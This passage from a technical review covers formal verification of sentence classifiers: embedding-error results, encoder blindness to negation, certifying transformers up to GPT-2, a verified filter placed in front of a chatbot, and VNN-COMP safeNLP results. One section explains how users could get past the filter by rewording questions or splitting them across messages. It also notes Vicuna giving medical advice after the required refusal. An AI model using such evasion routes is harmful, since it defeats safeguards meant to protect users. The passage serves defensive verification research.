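| Sentence-GPT, 2.7B | 91.8 | 75.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 |

The smallest encoder had the highest F1 in every column, and its regions were also the easiest to verify. The Sentence-GPT regions had 10⁵² to 10⁵⁵ times the volume, which the team gives as a reason for their lower verifiability. But volumes from different encoders are hard to compare. If one encoder produced numbers 60 times larger than another, its regions would have about 10⁵³ times the volume in 30 dimensions, even if both arranged the sentences the same way.

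### Embedding error

To measure how often unwanted sentences end up in the regions, the team defines embedding error. Let V be a set of embeddings of sentences from the wrong class. Set Fᵢ = 1 if region Sᵢ contains at least one member of V, and Fᵢ = 0 otherwise. Then

embedding error = 100 · (F₁ + … + Fₙ) / n.

A region that contains several unwanted sentences still counts only once. For V, the team used altered versions of the negative sentences, 40,270 for R-U-A-Robot and 12,709 for Medical. The table's last column shows how many of these fell inside the regions. The generalisability figures come from the test that apparently reused the sentences from which the regions were built.

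| Dataset | Encoder | Training | Verifiability (%) | Generalisability (%) | Regions with an error | Unwanted sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Sentence-BERT, 22M | Ordinary | 2.56 | 2.85 | 1 (0.03%) | 27 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Sentence-BERT, 22M | Adversarial | 15.92 | 19.00 | 1 (0.03%) | 72 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Sentence-BERT, 22M | Adversarial, with filtering | 21.89 | 21.65 | 3 (0.09%) | 101 |
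| R-U-A-Robot | Sentence-GPT, 1.3B | Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Sentence-GPT, 1.3B | Adversarial | 11.27 | 12.80 | 2 (0.06%) | 27 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Sentence-GPT, 2.7B | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Sentence-GPT, 2.7B | Adversarial | 11.63 | 13.52 | 1 (0.03%) | 18 |
| Medical | Sentence-BERT, 22M | Ordinary | 58.71 | 58.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | Sentence-BERT, 22M | Adversarial | 70.61 | 70.05 | 0 | 0 |
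| Medical | Sentence-BERT, 22M | Adversarial, with filtering | 73.47 | 70.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | Sentence-GPT, 1.3B | Ordinary | 11.02 | 13.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | Sentence-GPT, 1.3B | Adversarial | 20.19 | 20.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | Sentence-GPT, 2.7B | Ordinary | 13.44 | 16.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | Sentence-GPT, 2.7B | Adversarial | 24.92 | 25.48 | 0 | 0 |

On the R-U-A-Robot dataset, at most three of 3,400 regions contained an unwanted sentence, and none did on the Medical dataset. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but does not appear severe, and note that an engineer could in theory remove the faulty regions.

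### What the low error leaves out

The percentages seem to use the wrong denominator. Filtering can only shrink a box, so it should not add unwanted sentences, yet the number of faulty regions rose from one to three. The team probably counted errors only in proved regions, and filtering allowed Marabou to prove more of them. If so, the three errors are among about 744 proved regions, which is 0.4 per cent instead of 0.09. The single error under ordinary training is one in 87, or 1.1 per cent. For the Sentence-GPT networks with ordinary training, "no errors" means none in about 12 proved regions.

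A more serious omission is that V contains only altered negatives. A rephrasing of a positive sentence that loses the original meaning, such as the Vicuna rephrasing about enjoying conversation, never counts as an error, even though it lies inside its region by construction. The measure can detect a bad alteration only indirectly, if the box stretched to contain it also includes a negative sentence. Judging by the annotators' scores, about 2,400 of the 12,223 R-U-A-Robot rephrasings have the wrong label. If a tenth of these were in proved regions, they would outnumber the 101 unwanted sentences in the table by more than two to one.

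The sentences in V may also be a poor sample. Only 12.5 per cent of the word-level changes to R-U-A-Robot negatives passed the cosine filter, compared with 99 per cent for positives. All three encoders gave almost the same figure, which suggests a fault in the data, such as a mismatch between altered sentences and originals. The paper does not explain the low pass rate. These sentences make up 43 per cent of V for that dataset.

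The Medical regions may contain unwanted sentences even though the sample turned up none. The 12,709 sentences are variants of only about 1,050 posts. If those posts were an independent random sample of non-medical messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The posts also come from randomly chosen Reddit forums, so few of them are likely to resemble medical questions. A non-medical sentence that mentions a symptom, such as "This homework gives me a headache", would be a harder test.

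Doubtful labels could make the error look too high instead. The R-U-A-Robot training data labels "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, although shuffling the words of a positive question can produce nearly the same text. Two of the unwanted sentences the team lists, "You a chump" and "You a liar", clearly belong to the other class. A third is the altered question about a computer with emotions. The paper treats the original sentence as negative here, but in the human check it cites the same pair as an example of an alteration that lost the positive label.

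### Negation in current encoders

More recent tests of encoders use pairs of sentences that differ by one deliberate change of meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared sentences with their simple negations, such as "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". Every encoder tested gave these pairs similarities between 0.6 and 1, so the 0.6 filter would have kept essentially all the negations. One encoder gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.94 with its negation and 0.82 with a paraphrase.

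A check in a deployed system failed in the same way. It was supposed to flag a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60, but *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found that it flagged none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96. The evidence comes from one system and small sets of examples, but the lowest similarity among the 56 changes was 0.83, well above the threshold.

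Encoders related to those used by Casadio and colleagues also do poorly at telling paraphrases from sentences with a changed meaning. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, changed one element, and generated new sentences from the graphs. It then tested whether 29 encoders placed the original closer to a true paraphrase or to the changed sentence. The changed sentence was at least as close as the paraphrase in 31 per cent of cases for antonyms, 29 per cent for negation and 21 per cent for swapped roles, as in "the tiger bites the snake". On the set with more varied paraphrases, the best encoder had a combined score of 0.80, while a larger model from the same family as the Sentence-BERT model scored 0.56 and a small Sentence-GPT model scored 0.40.

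Encoders do detect negation, however. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) compared an English sentence and its altered version with a translation of the original into another language. Negation was the easiest change for the encoders to detect, though none detected it perfectly, and accuracy fell on longer texts. The negated sentence in *Sentence Smith* keeps most of the original's words while the paraphrase replaces many of them, whereas neither English sentence in *ALEE* has this advantage in shared wording. Similarly, Frias found that when a reversal and a paraphrase shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoder set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Encoders therefore seem to detect reversals but often give them less weight than changes of wording.

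The choice of encoder matters too. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in sentences. A Dutch encoder separated the two kinds of insertion almost completely on short descriptions of skills. With the older FastText, inserting "not" moved the embedding less than inserting an article did.

High similarity does not prove that a sentence with reversed meaning falls inside a box. For vectors of length 1, the similarity of 0.96 in the drug example corresponds to a distance of 0.28, or about 0.05 per coordinate if spread evenly over 30 coordinates. That is just at the edge of the larger ε-cubes. A real change would be uneven, and a sentence falls outside if it exceeds the limit in even one coordinate. Negation also rarely changes the label in the two chatbot datasets, since "Can u tell me if you are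 not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity. It matters more for film reviews or for a filter that separates safe instructions from dangerous ones.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Cao gives more weight to the coordinates that respond to negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders further on examples of negation and hedging. A separate model can also judge each pair of sentences, as in *perturber* (2026), which uses a large language model to check that small edits keep the meaning. Such judges also need testing, since a model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another scored 0.83 on Frias's first set of examples, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.53 on a set written separately.

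A more direct test would be to write near-misses for each positive sentence, such as "Are you a liar?" for "Are you a robot?", have people label them, and count how many fall inside verified regions.

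## Including the encoder in the proof, or using the classifier as a filter

A proof about the small classifier N covers a new sentence only if the encoder E places that sentence inside a verified region S. To guarantee the label for a whole set of rewordings in advance, a verifier would have to show that

E(x) is in S for every x in X,

where X contains the word vectors of all the rewordings. Looking up the vector for each word or token is a matter of reading a table, so that step needs no proof. Everything after it is a neural network, usually one far larger than N. Some researchers try to verify this network directly. Casadio and colleagues suggest leaving it unverified and using the small classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot.

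### Recurrent networks

The interval proofs that Jia and colleagues published in 2019 already ran from word vectors to the label, but interval bounds are loose. POPQORN, a system from the same year, applied linear bounds to recurrent networks, including LSTMs. An LSTM updates its internal state at each word by

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ,

where fₜ, iₜ and gₜ are curved functions of the current word and the network's previous output. The verifier therefore has to bound products of uncertain numbers. POPQORN encloses them between planes, much as CROWN encloses a ReLU between two lines. The errors accumulate because each step uses the result of the last one. If the bounds widened by 10 per cent at every word, they would be 117 times as wide after 50 words.

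Cert-RNN (2021) used zonotopes, which track quantities that depend on the same words. In their survey of earlier work, Casadio and colleagues report that this gave tighter bounds than POPQORN and made the proofs much faster. Both systems verified balls around word vectors, in networks with roughly 100,000 parameters. POPQORN was tested on questions sorted by type, and Cert-RNN on film reviews and toxic comments.

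Rounding doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle for networks of this kind. Xie and Alanwar recomputed all their certificates for synonym substitutions, including those for LSTMs, with every bound rounded outwards, and none of the results changed.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers replace the step-by-step state with attention, which lets each word draw directly on the others. For every word i, the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them linear functions of the word's current vector. It then computes

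- a score for each pair of words, aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors,
- a weight for each score, sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ), and
- a new vector for each word, oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ.

The formula for the weights is the softmax function. It makes them positive and ensures that they add up to 1.

The scores are hard to bound because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose q = 1 + e and k = 1 − e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − e², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of q and k, each from 0 to 2, so it puts the product between 0 and 4. Linear bounds can be tighter, but no straight line matches the curve exactly. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes two families of adjustable linear bounds for these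 products.

Softmax adds a further difficulty because changing one score changes every weight. Suppose two words both have the value 10. Their weighted average is 10 whatever the weights are. If a verifier uses only the bounds on each weight, say 0.12 to 0.88, and not the constraint that the weights add up to 1, it can only bound the average between 2.4 and 17.6.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact limits of such an average when each score has its own interval. Raising a word's score raises the average if the word's value is above the average, and lowers it if the value is below. The average is therefore highest when every word with a value above some threshold has its highest score and every other word has its lowest. To find the maximum, the verifier sorts the values and tries each possible threshold. For 128 words, this means checking about 130 candidates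 instead of all 2¹²⁸ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so any further improvement has to use the connections between scores, or between scores and values. Their experiments used small attention models for images, so the gain for text classifiers is still unmeasured.

### From small transformers to GPT-2

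In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published a verifier for transformers based on linear bounds. It proved that the correct label stays the most probable throughout a ball around the word vectors. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes with some of their unknowns limited jointly, for example by requiring their squares to add up to at most 1, so the region can be round as well as box-shaped. DeepT's average certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds, was 28 times that of the best earlier method. Both systems handled transformers with roughly a million parameters, trained mainly on reviews.

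DeepT also certified long texts in which any word could change to any of its synonyms. Checking every combination separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. These proofs include the language network and cover real sentences, so they close the gap left by a proof about N alone, but only for word substitutions in small models.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extends certification to the kind of transformer used in GPT models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It shows that a model with one such layer is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network, so methods for recurrent networks can be applied to it. The result covers only one-layer models, while practical language models have many layers.

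The largest model with a reported result about its final output is GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The result comes from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the study of attention heads by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. Their sets are zonotopes whose expressions may also contain products of the unknowns. This keeps terms such as e² exact and lets the verifier use the fact that attention weights add up to 1.

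To get through several layers, the method approximates the network near the original text by

f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + Jδ,

where J contains the slope of every output with respect to every input. For GPT-2 small it keeps the 128 most influential columns of J out of 6,144 and puts everything else into an error term. The 6,144 columns correspond to eight tokens with 768 numbers each, so these were very short texts.

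The table shows the percentage of cases certified and the percentage in which random sampling and gradient attacks found no violation. The second figure is an upper limit on what any sound method could certify.

| Model | Property | ε | Certified | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Label of a film review sentence | 0.002 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Most-attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
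| GPT-2 small (124M) | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Next token, compared with the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Next token, compared with the whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40.0 | – |

GPT-2 medium is the largest model in the table, but the certificate covers only one internal property, and each case took about 45 minutes. For GPT-2 small, the 90 per cent figure is for proofs that the predicted token stays ahead of the other 19 most likely tokens. Including the roughly 50,000 other tokens in the vocabulary reduces the result to 20 of the 50 test cases, mainly because the method bounds their scores very loosely.

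The results for several layers also fall short of strict proofs. The strict limit on the error term is loose, and Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the error from samples and multiply the estimate by 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. Sampling can miss the largest error, and multiplying the estimate makes it less likely to be too low but doesn't rule that out, although they describe all their certificates as sound. Their attacks found no false certificate in 450 tests. The results for the first layer do not depend on this estimate.

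General-purpose verifiers have trouble with models of this size even if they accept the architecture. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists recurrent networks and transformers among the architectures that α,β-CROWN supports. But CROWN, the bounding method that α,β-CROWN builds on, certified only 0.2 per cent of cases when Zhang and colleagues applied it to the second layer of GPT-2 small, while interval arithmetic certified 26.9 per cent. Randomised smoothing can handle much larger models, but its guarantees are only statistical.

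### The regions are still small

Verifying a larger part of the system does not by itself put more sentences into the region. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) suggests that a certified ε can remove concern about synonym substitutions within the region. This holds for synonyms whose vectors are within ε of the original word's, but there may be none. In BERT-tiny, replacing any token takes a text out of a cube with ε = 0.002, so the 95 per cent result covers no change of wording. If tokens are similarly spaced in GPT-2, the next-token results for that model do not cover any either.

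Zhang and colleagues used five paraphrases to build regions that extended up to 3,500 times as far as the cubes, but over these regions they certified only properties of attention in BERT-tiny's first layer. All five paraphrases had to have the same number of tokens, because the region assigns one set of vectors to each position. This excludes most rephrasings, which change the length.

Some of the properties people would like to prove are also false. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one content word at a time with a synonym from the dictionary database WordNet, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21 per cent of cases. A good language model may have reason to change its prediction when a synonym is substituted, and a classifier's label should be more stable. But if a synonym does change the label, no verifier can prove that the label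 is stable over a region containing both versions of the text.

### Proving a model block by block

Ladner and Althoff start with a region that contains every combination of synonyms, built from one convex hull per token. They report that the bounds often become too loose as this region passes through attention layers, and that a large model may be too big to verify in a single query. They therefore verify individual layers. For each layer, they embed altered versions of a sentence, run them through the model up to that layer, and use the convex hull of the resulting vectors as the input region.

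The proofs concern sparse autoencoders and transcoders, simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a layer. The verifier bounds how far such a network's output can differ from what it is meant to reproduce. Ladner and Althoff applied this to GPT-2 and larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B. This shows that a verifier can handle components of a model with a billion parameters, but the proofs don't cover the model's answers or establish whether an unsampled rewording would stay inside the hull.

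To connect the layers, they propose to give every block of the model an input box and prove that

every output of block k lies in the input box of block k + 1.

If this holds for each block, a guarantee about the first box extends to the end of the model. The last box could in principle be a semantic region for a small classifier, which would supply the missing proof about E. The boxes do not currently fit together. In an example from the sixth layer of GPT-2, the region Ladner and Althoff verified was about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the bounds and might require larger boxes in later layers. They suggest spending more computation on each block or retraining the model so that its outputs vary less.

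### A verified filter in front of a chatbot

Casadio and colleagues think verifiers may never catch up with the growth of language models. In their design, each message first goes through an encoder and a small classifier. If the classifier labels the message as a question about the chatbot's identity or a medical question, a rule-based program answers it with a fixed reply. All other messages go to the chatbot. The fixed replies cannot contain invented medical advice or a claim to be human, so the main risk is that the classifier misses a question.

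If a message falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier labels it positive and therefore that the filter sends the fixed reply. The label may be a false alarm, as when the filter responds to "You a liar" by disclosing that the system is a language model.

Casadio and colleagues suggest using both the verified regions and the classifier's own label, so that the filter can also catch questions outside the regions. However, the classifier already labels every point in a verified region positive, so checking the regions as well would not catch any additional messages. The benefit of the proof is that the operator knows, before anyone uses the system, that no message in those regions will get past the filter.

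A simpler filter could give the same protection without a proof by storing the boxes and sending every message that falls inside one to the fixed reply, whatever the classifier's label. Checking a message against 3,400 boxes in 30 dimensions takes at most 204,000 numerical comparisons, which is little computation compared with running the encoder. This rule would also cover the boxes that the verifier failed to prove, though boxes containing the wrong sentences would cause more false alarms. A proof is more useful if the classifier has to work without stored boxes, or if an engineer wants to compare classifiers before choosing one.

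Outside the verified regions, the filter depends on the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The table combines two results to show what would happen to 100 altered versions of positive sentences. Both results are for the network trained on regions from which the team had removed dissimilar rephrasings.

| Outcome | R-U-A-Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, inside a verified region | 22 | 71 |
| Caught, outside all verified regions | 72 | 24 |
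| Missed and sent to the chatbot | 6 | 5 |

These figures are rough, because the two results may come from different samples of sentences. The first row is probably too high, since the coverage test seems to have reused the sentences that defined the regions. Casadio and colleagues argue that covering 22 per cent still gives a robust filter for R-U-A-Robot, because its positive class contains many rewordings of the same question. But more than three-quarters of the questions the filter catches have no guarantee.

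A user can evade the filter without breaking the proof by finding a wording that lies outside the regions and that the classifier gets wrong. People who sincerely ask whether they are talking to a machine have little reason to do this, but someone who wants medical advice from a chatbot that refuses to give it does, and can tell from each reply whether the attempt worked. If the filter misses 5 per cent of wordings and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 64 per cent. The classifiers in these experiments also judge one short text at a time, so a user could try spreading a question over several messages.

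Reversing the default would give stronger protection. The filter could pass a message to the chatbot only if it fell inside a region verified as safe, and send everything else to the fixed reply. But the safe class covers every other subject people might raise, so with only a few thousand boxes, most ordinary messages would get the fixed reply. Any dangerous message inside a "safe" region would also be certain to reach the chatbot.

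### The 2023 test of Vicuna

When Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to answer identity questions and medical queries with fixed replies, its F1 scores were only 55 per cent for identity questions and 64 per cent for medical queries. Accepting other wordings of the disclosure raised the identity score by about a point. Some of the medical replies gave the required refusal and then explicit medical advice, so the real success rate may have been lower.

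These scores are worse than they look. On R-U-A-Robot, Vicuna's precision was 52 per cent and its recall 58 per cent, so if the two classes were equally common among the answers counted, it gave the fixed reply to about 58 per cent of the identity questions and 55 per cent of the other messages. A program that gave the fixed reply to every message would have an F1 of 67 per cent on R-U-A-Robot and about 65 per cent on Medical, higher than Vicuna's on both.

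The test therefore shows that Vicuna could hardly follow this instruction. It is weak evidence that chatbots need a separate filter today, because far more capable models have replaced Vicuna. A useful comparison would run a current chatbot, a current guardrail classifier and the small verified classifier on the same sentences, and count missed questions and false alarms.

### What disclosure laws require

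Casadio and colleagues argue that, to comply with disclosure laws, a chatbot would in theory have to recognise questions about its identity with 100 per cent accuracy. They mention a 2018 California law and the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in the article they cite.

Article 50 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt. People must receive the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction with the system. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty.

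The article does not require formal verification or set a minimum accuracy for recognising questions. A clear notice at the start of a conversation can inform the user without any classifier. California's law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is likewise enough to avoid liability under that law. A filter could still stop a chatbot from contradicting the notice later.

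## Software, benchmarks and competition results

Casadio and colleagues released the code that builds their sentence regions as a Python library, ANTONIO, and used the same pipeline to create a benchmark for the annual verifier competition. The library defines which vectors a query covers and the verifier checks whether the query holds, so changing either one can change the percentage of regions proved.

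### ANTONIO, from dataset to queries

ANTONIO takes a dataset of sentences with class labels and produces a trained classifier, a set of regions and a file for each query. The user can change or skip any stage in between.

| Stage | What the library supplies | What the user can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | R-U-A-Robot as the worked example | Any text classification dataset |
| Altered sentences | Character, word and sentence changes | Which changes to apply and combine |
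| Embedding | Sentence-BERT, 384 numbers | Any other encoder |
| Preparation | Rotation, then reduction by PCA | Either step, neither, or a replacement |
| Regions | ε-cubes, whole-class boxes, clusters, boxes around altered sentences | Which kind to use, for training and for verification |
| Training | Ordinary, augmented or adversarial | Any combination with the regions above |
| Evaluation | Accuracy, accuracy on altered test sentences, percentage of boxes verified | Other measures and other verifiers |

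The 2023 version of the library connects directly to two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou, collects their results and computes statistics. For other tools, it exports the classifier and the boxes in the competition's standard formats. Casadio and colleagues' flow chart of the library shows eight ways to train the same classifier: one ordinary, two with augmented data, and five that search different kinds of region for adversarial examples.

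Earlier systems for word substitution, such as the one by Jia and colleagues, built the region into the verification algorithm. Casadio and colleagues separated the two so that people could use existing verifiers and produce benchmarks in a uniform way. But when users choose their own regions and encoders, a result such as 70 per cent of boxes passing can mean very different things depending on the size of the boxes and the encoder, so comparing verifiers requires a fixed set of queries.

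### A query in ONNX and VNN-LIB

A query consists of a network file and a property file. The network file uses ONNX, a general format for exchanging neural networks, which stores a network as a sequence of operations and their weights. The text classifiers multiply the input by a matrix, add a vector, apply the ReLU, multiply by a second matrix and add a second vector.

The property file uses VNN-LIB, which lists the conditions that a counterexample must satisfy. Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, the region is the box from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second, and the required class has the score Y_0. In version 1.0 of the format, the file is:

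```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.1))
(assert (<= X_0 0.3))
(assert (>= X_1 0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.7))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The first four conditions describe the box. The last negates the property by requiring the wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. If no input meets all five conditions, the answer is "unsat" and the property holds. A box in 30 dimensions needs 60 conditions instead of four, and with more than two classes the last condition becomes a list of alternatives, one for each wrong class. Neither file contains the sentences from which ANTONIO built the box, so an engineer who wants to interpret a counterexample has to keep them separately.

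### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 did not define its syntax precisely, and each team wrote its own parser, so the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The format also could not express some properties. In one aircraft benchmark, for example, the permitted output was meant to depend on the input, so the network was modified to copy its inputs to its outputs, where the property file could refer to them.

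VNN-LIB 2.0, released in May 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types, and comes with parsers for languages including C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. It also allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks or several uses of one network. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, every benchmark in the main track provided queries in both the old and new formats, while four in the secondary track used only the new one. Tools could still fall back on version 1.0 for anything they did not recognise, but the organisers hope to drop that version next year.

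An ordinary sentence box gains nothing from this, since version 1.0 already expresses it completely. The benefit for text would come from other shapes. A rotated box has limits on weighted sums of the coordinates,

lᵢ ≤ Vᵢ₁x₁ + … + Vᵢₘxₘ ≤ uᵢ,

and version 1.0 had no way to state such conditions, so each rotation needed an extra layer in the network. With the new format, every sentence could have its own rotation while the network file stayed the same. A query could also refer to two classifiers and ask whether a retrained one ever disagrees with its predecessor inside a region. The verifier still has to be able to answer such a query, which is a separate matter from being able to read it.

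Matthew Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and others developed Vehicle, a higher-level specification language. The user writes a property in the units of the original problem, and a compiler translates it into verifier queries or a training loss. This suits the aircraft networks, where a simple formula converts feet into network inputs. For text, the encoder does the conversion, and although a user can state the box property neatly in Vehicle, they still have to obtain the box from a program like ANTONIO.

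### Five results on the same sentences

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on regions built from Polyjuice's versions of the 989 medical queries. They had adversarially trained the classifier on those same regions.

| Verifier | Shape of region | Regions proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Box | 88.41 |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24 |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36 |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73 |
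| CORA | Box | 29.10 |

The four box results are for the same network and regions, so they differ only because of the tools and their settings. CORA with boxes proved the classifier safe on fewer than a third of the regions, although it was safe on at least 88 per cent. Verifiability figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same verifier.

The gap of 28 percentage points between ERAN and CORA on boxes may come from the slope of the line that bounds an unstable ReLU from below. With a single hidden layer, the standard forms of their methods differ only in this slope, which is 0 or 1 for ERAN and u/(u − l) for CORA's zonotopes. If both tools used these standard forms, the slope accounts for the whole gap.

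CORA's two results are for different properties, because a zonotope drawn around the same embeddings leaves out much of the box. The zonotope result is higher partly because it covers a smaller region.

The ranking is also weak evidence about the tools in general, because it comes from one small network and one kind of region, and CORA has changed since then. The version entered in the 2025 competition splits both the inputs and the ReLUs. Proving every region may be impossible, because some of the 11.59 per cent that α,β-CROWN left unproved may contain counterexamples, and no sound tool could prove those regions.

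### safeNLP

The safeNLP benchmark has been part of the competition since 2024 and is the only one in the 2026 main track on sentence classification. It has two adversarially trained classifiers, one for R-U-A-Robot and one for Medical, with the same small architecture as before. Its boxes are the mixed kind, built from character changes, word changes and rephrasings generated by Vicuna.

The organisers limit each benchmark to six hours of total running time. Casadio and colleagues chose 1,080 boxes at random and allowed 20 seconds for each, which adds up to six hours. With five seconds per box, they could have included nearly all the boxes from both datasets.

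The competition's statistics list one network and 1,054 property files for the 1,080 queries, although the description specifies two networks. This is probably because the two datasets have files with the same names in separate folders, and the count treated files with the same name as one file.

A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. A timeout scores zero, and there is no bonus for speed. The table shows the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues published under their strict rule for counterexamples, alongside the 2026 results. "Penalised" means an incorrect answer or an invalid or missing counterexample. "Unsolved" is the rest of the 1,080.

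| Tool | 2025: proved | Refuted | Penalised | Unsolved | 2026: proved | Refuted | Penalised | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 0 | 0 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | – | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 0 | 102 | 387 | 660 | 0 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 0 | 10 | 390 | 573 | 86 | 31 |
| Bright | – | – | – | – | 278 | 659 | 0 | 143 |
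| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 0 | 104 | 262 | 579 | 54 | 185 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 1 | 97 | 258 | 639 | 0 | 183 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 | 0 | 732 | 254 | 645 | 0 | 181 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | – | 161 | 662 | 0 | 257 |
| n2v | – | – | – | – | 161 | 644 | 0 | 275 |
| ACT | – | – | – | – | 139 | 585 | 0 | 356 |
| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 21 | 49 | 0 | 203 | 0 | 877 |
| Agate | – | – | – | – | 162 | 0 | 661 | 257 |

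α,β-CROWN settled every query in both years. In 2026 Vibecheck did too. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it also came second in the competition as a whole.

### Differences between the two years

The number of provable boxes fell from 433 to 418, probably because the organisers drew a new random sample of boxes. A change of 15 in 1,080 is no larger than chance would produce, so it probably doesn't reflect a difference in the classifiers or the tools. The split between proofs and refutations also changed in several other benchmarks, but it was the same in both years for the aircraft queries, which are a fixed set.

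The larger changes in individual tools' results were not due to chance. CORA proved 80 fewer boxes than in 2025 and nnenum 78 fewer, while PyRAT proved 56 more after moving from an ordinary processor to a machine with a graphics card. Each row therefore describes one version of a tool in one configuration, and may not reliably show how well the underlying method works.

### Penalties and false proofs

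In 2025, at least 362 of SobolBox's 795 proofs were false, because α,β-CROWN refuted 647 of the 1,080 queries, leaving only 433 that could be true. SobolBox infers its answers from samples, so some false proofs were to be expected.

Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted against another tool only if it violated the property exactly, with no error allowed, when the organisers reran it on their own machine. This rule penalised only 21 of SobolBox's answers. When the organisers allowed an error of one millionth, SobolBox kept 413 proofs but received 403 penalties, and its score on the benchmark dropped from 64 to zero. Hundreds of counterexamples must therefore have missed the exact conditions by a tiny amount, perhaps because they lay on the edge of a box and rounding pushed them outside.

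The penalties in 2026 seem to have a different cause. NeuralSAT's 573 accepted refutations and 86 penalties add up to 659, close to the 662 boxes that contained a violation. Most of its penalties were therefore probably for real violations that it reported with an unacceptable counterexample, not for false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, received 661 penalties, and its developer blames its poor showing partly on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. For someone relying on a verified text filter, a false proof is much worse than an unusable counterexample because it hides an error.

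### How hard the queries are

SuperSimple, the minimal tool that does no splitting, settled 76 per cent of the safeNLP queries in 2026 and found all 662 counterexamples. The difficult part of the benchmark is therefore the remaining 257 boxes. All of them are safe, but proving this requires a better bound or some splitting.

The official scores hide much of this because a refutation earns as many points as a proof. A tool that found every counterexample but proved nothing would score 61 out of 100. CORA scored 83, although it proved only 258 of the 418 provable boxes (62 per cent). PyRAT proved 93 per cent of them and SuperSimple 39 per cent.

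Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that are no longer useful. He suggests that a benchmark is largely solved if such a simple tool can settle almost all of it, as SuperSimple did with 149 of 150 queries about malware classifiers. By that standard, safeNLP still separates basic tools from good ones, but not the two best from each other. Both solved every query, so the benchmark can't measure further progress in what they can prove. A shorter time limit or a larger classifier would make it somewhat harder.

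### What a refuted box means

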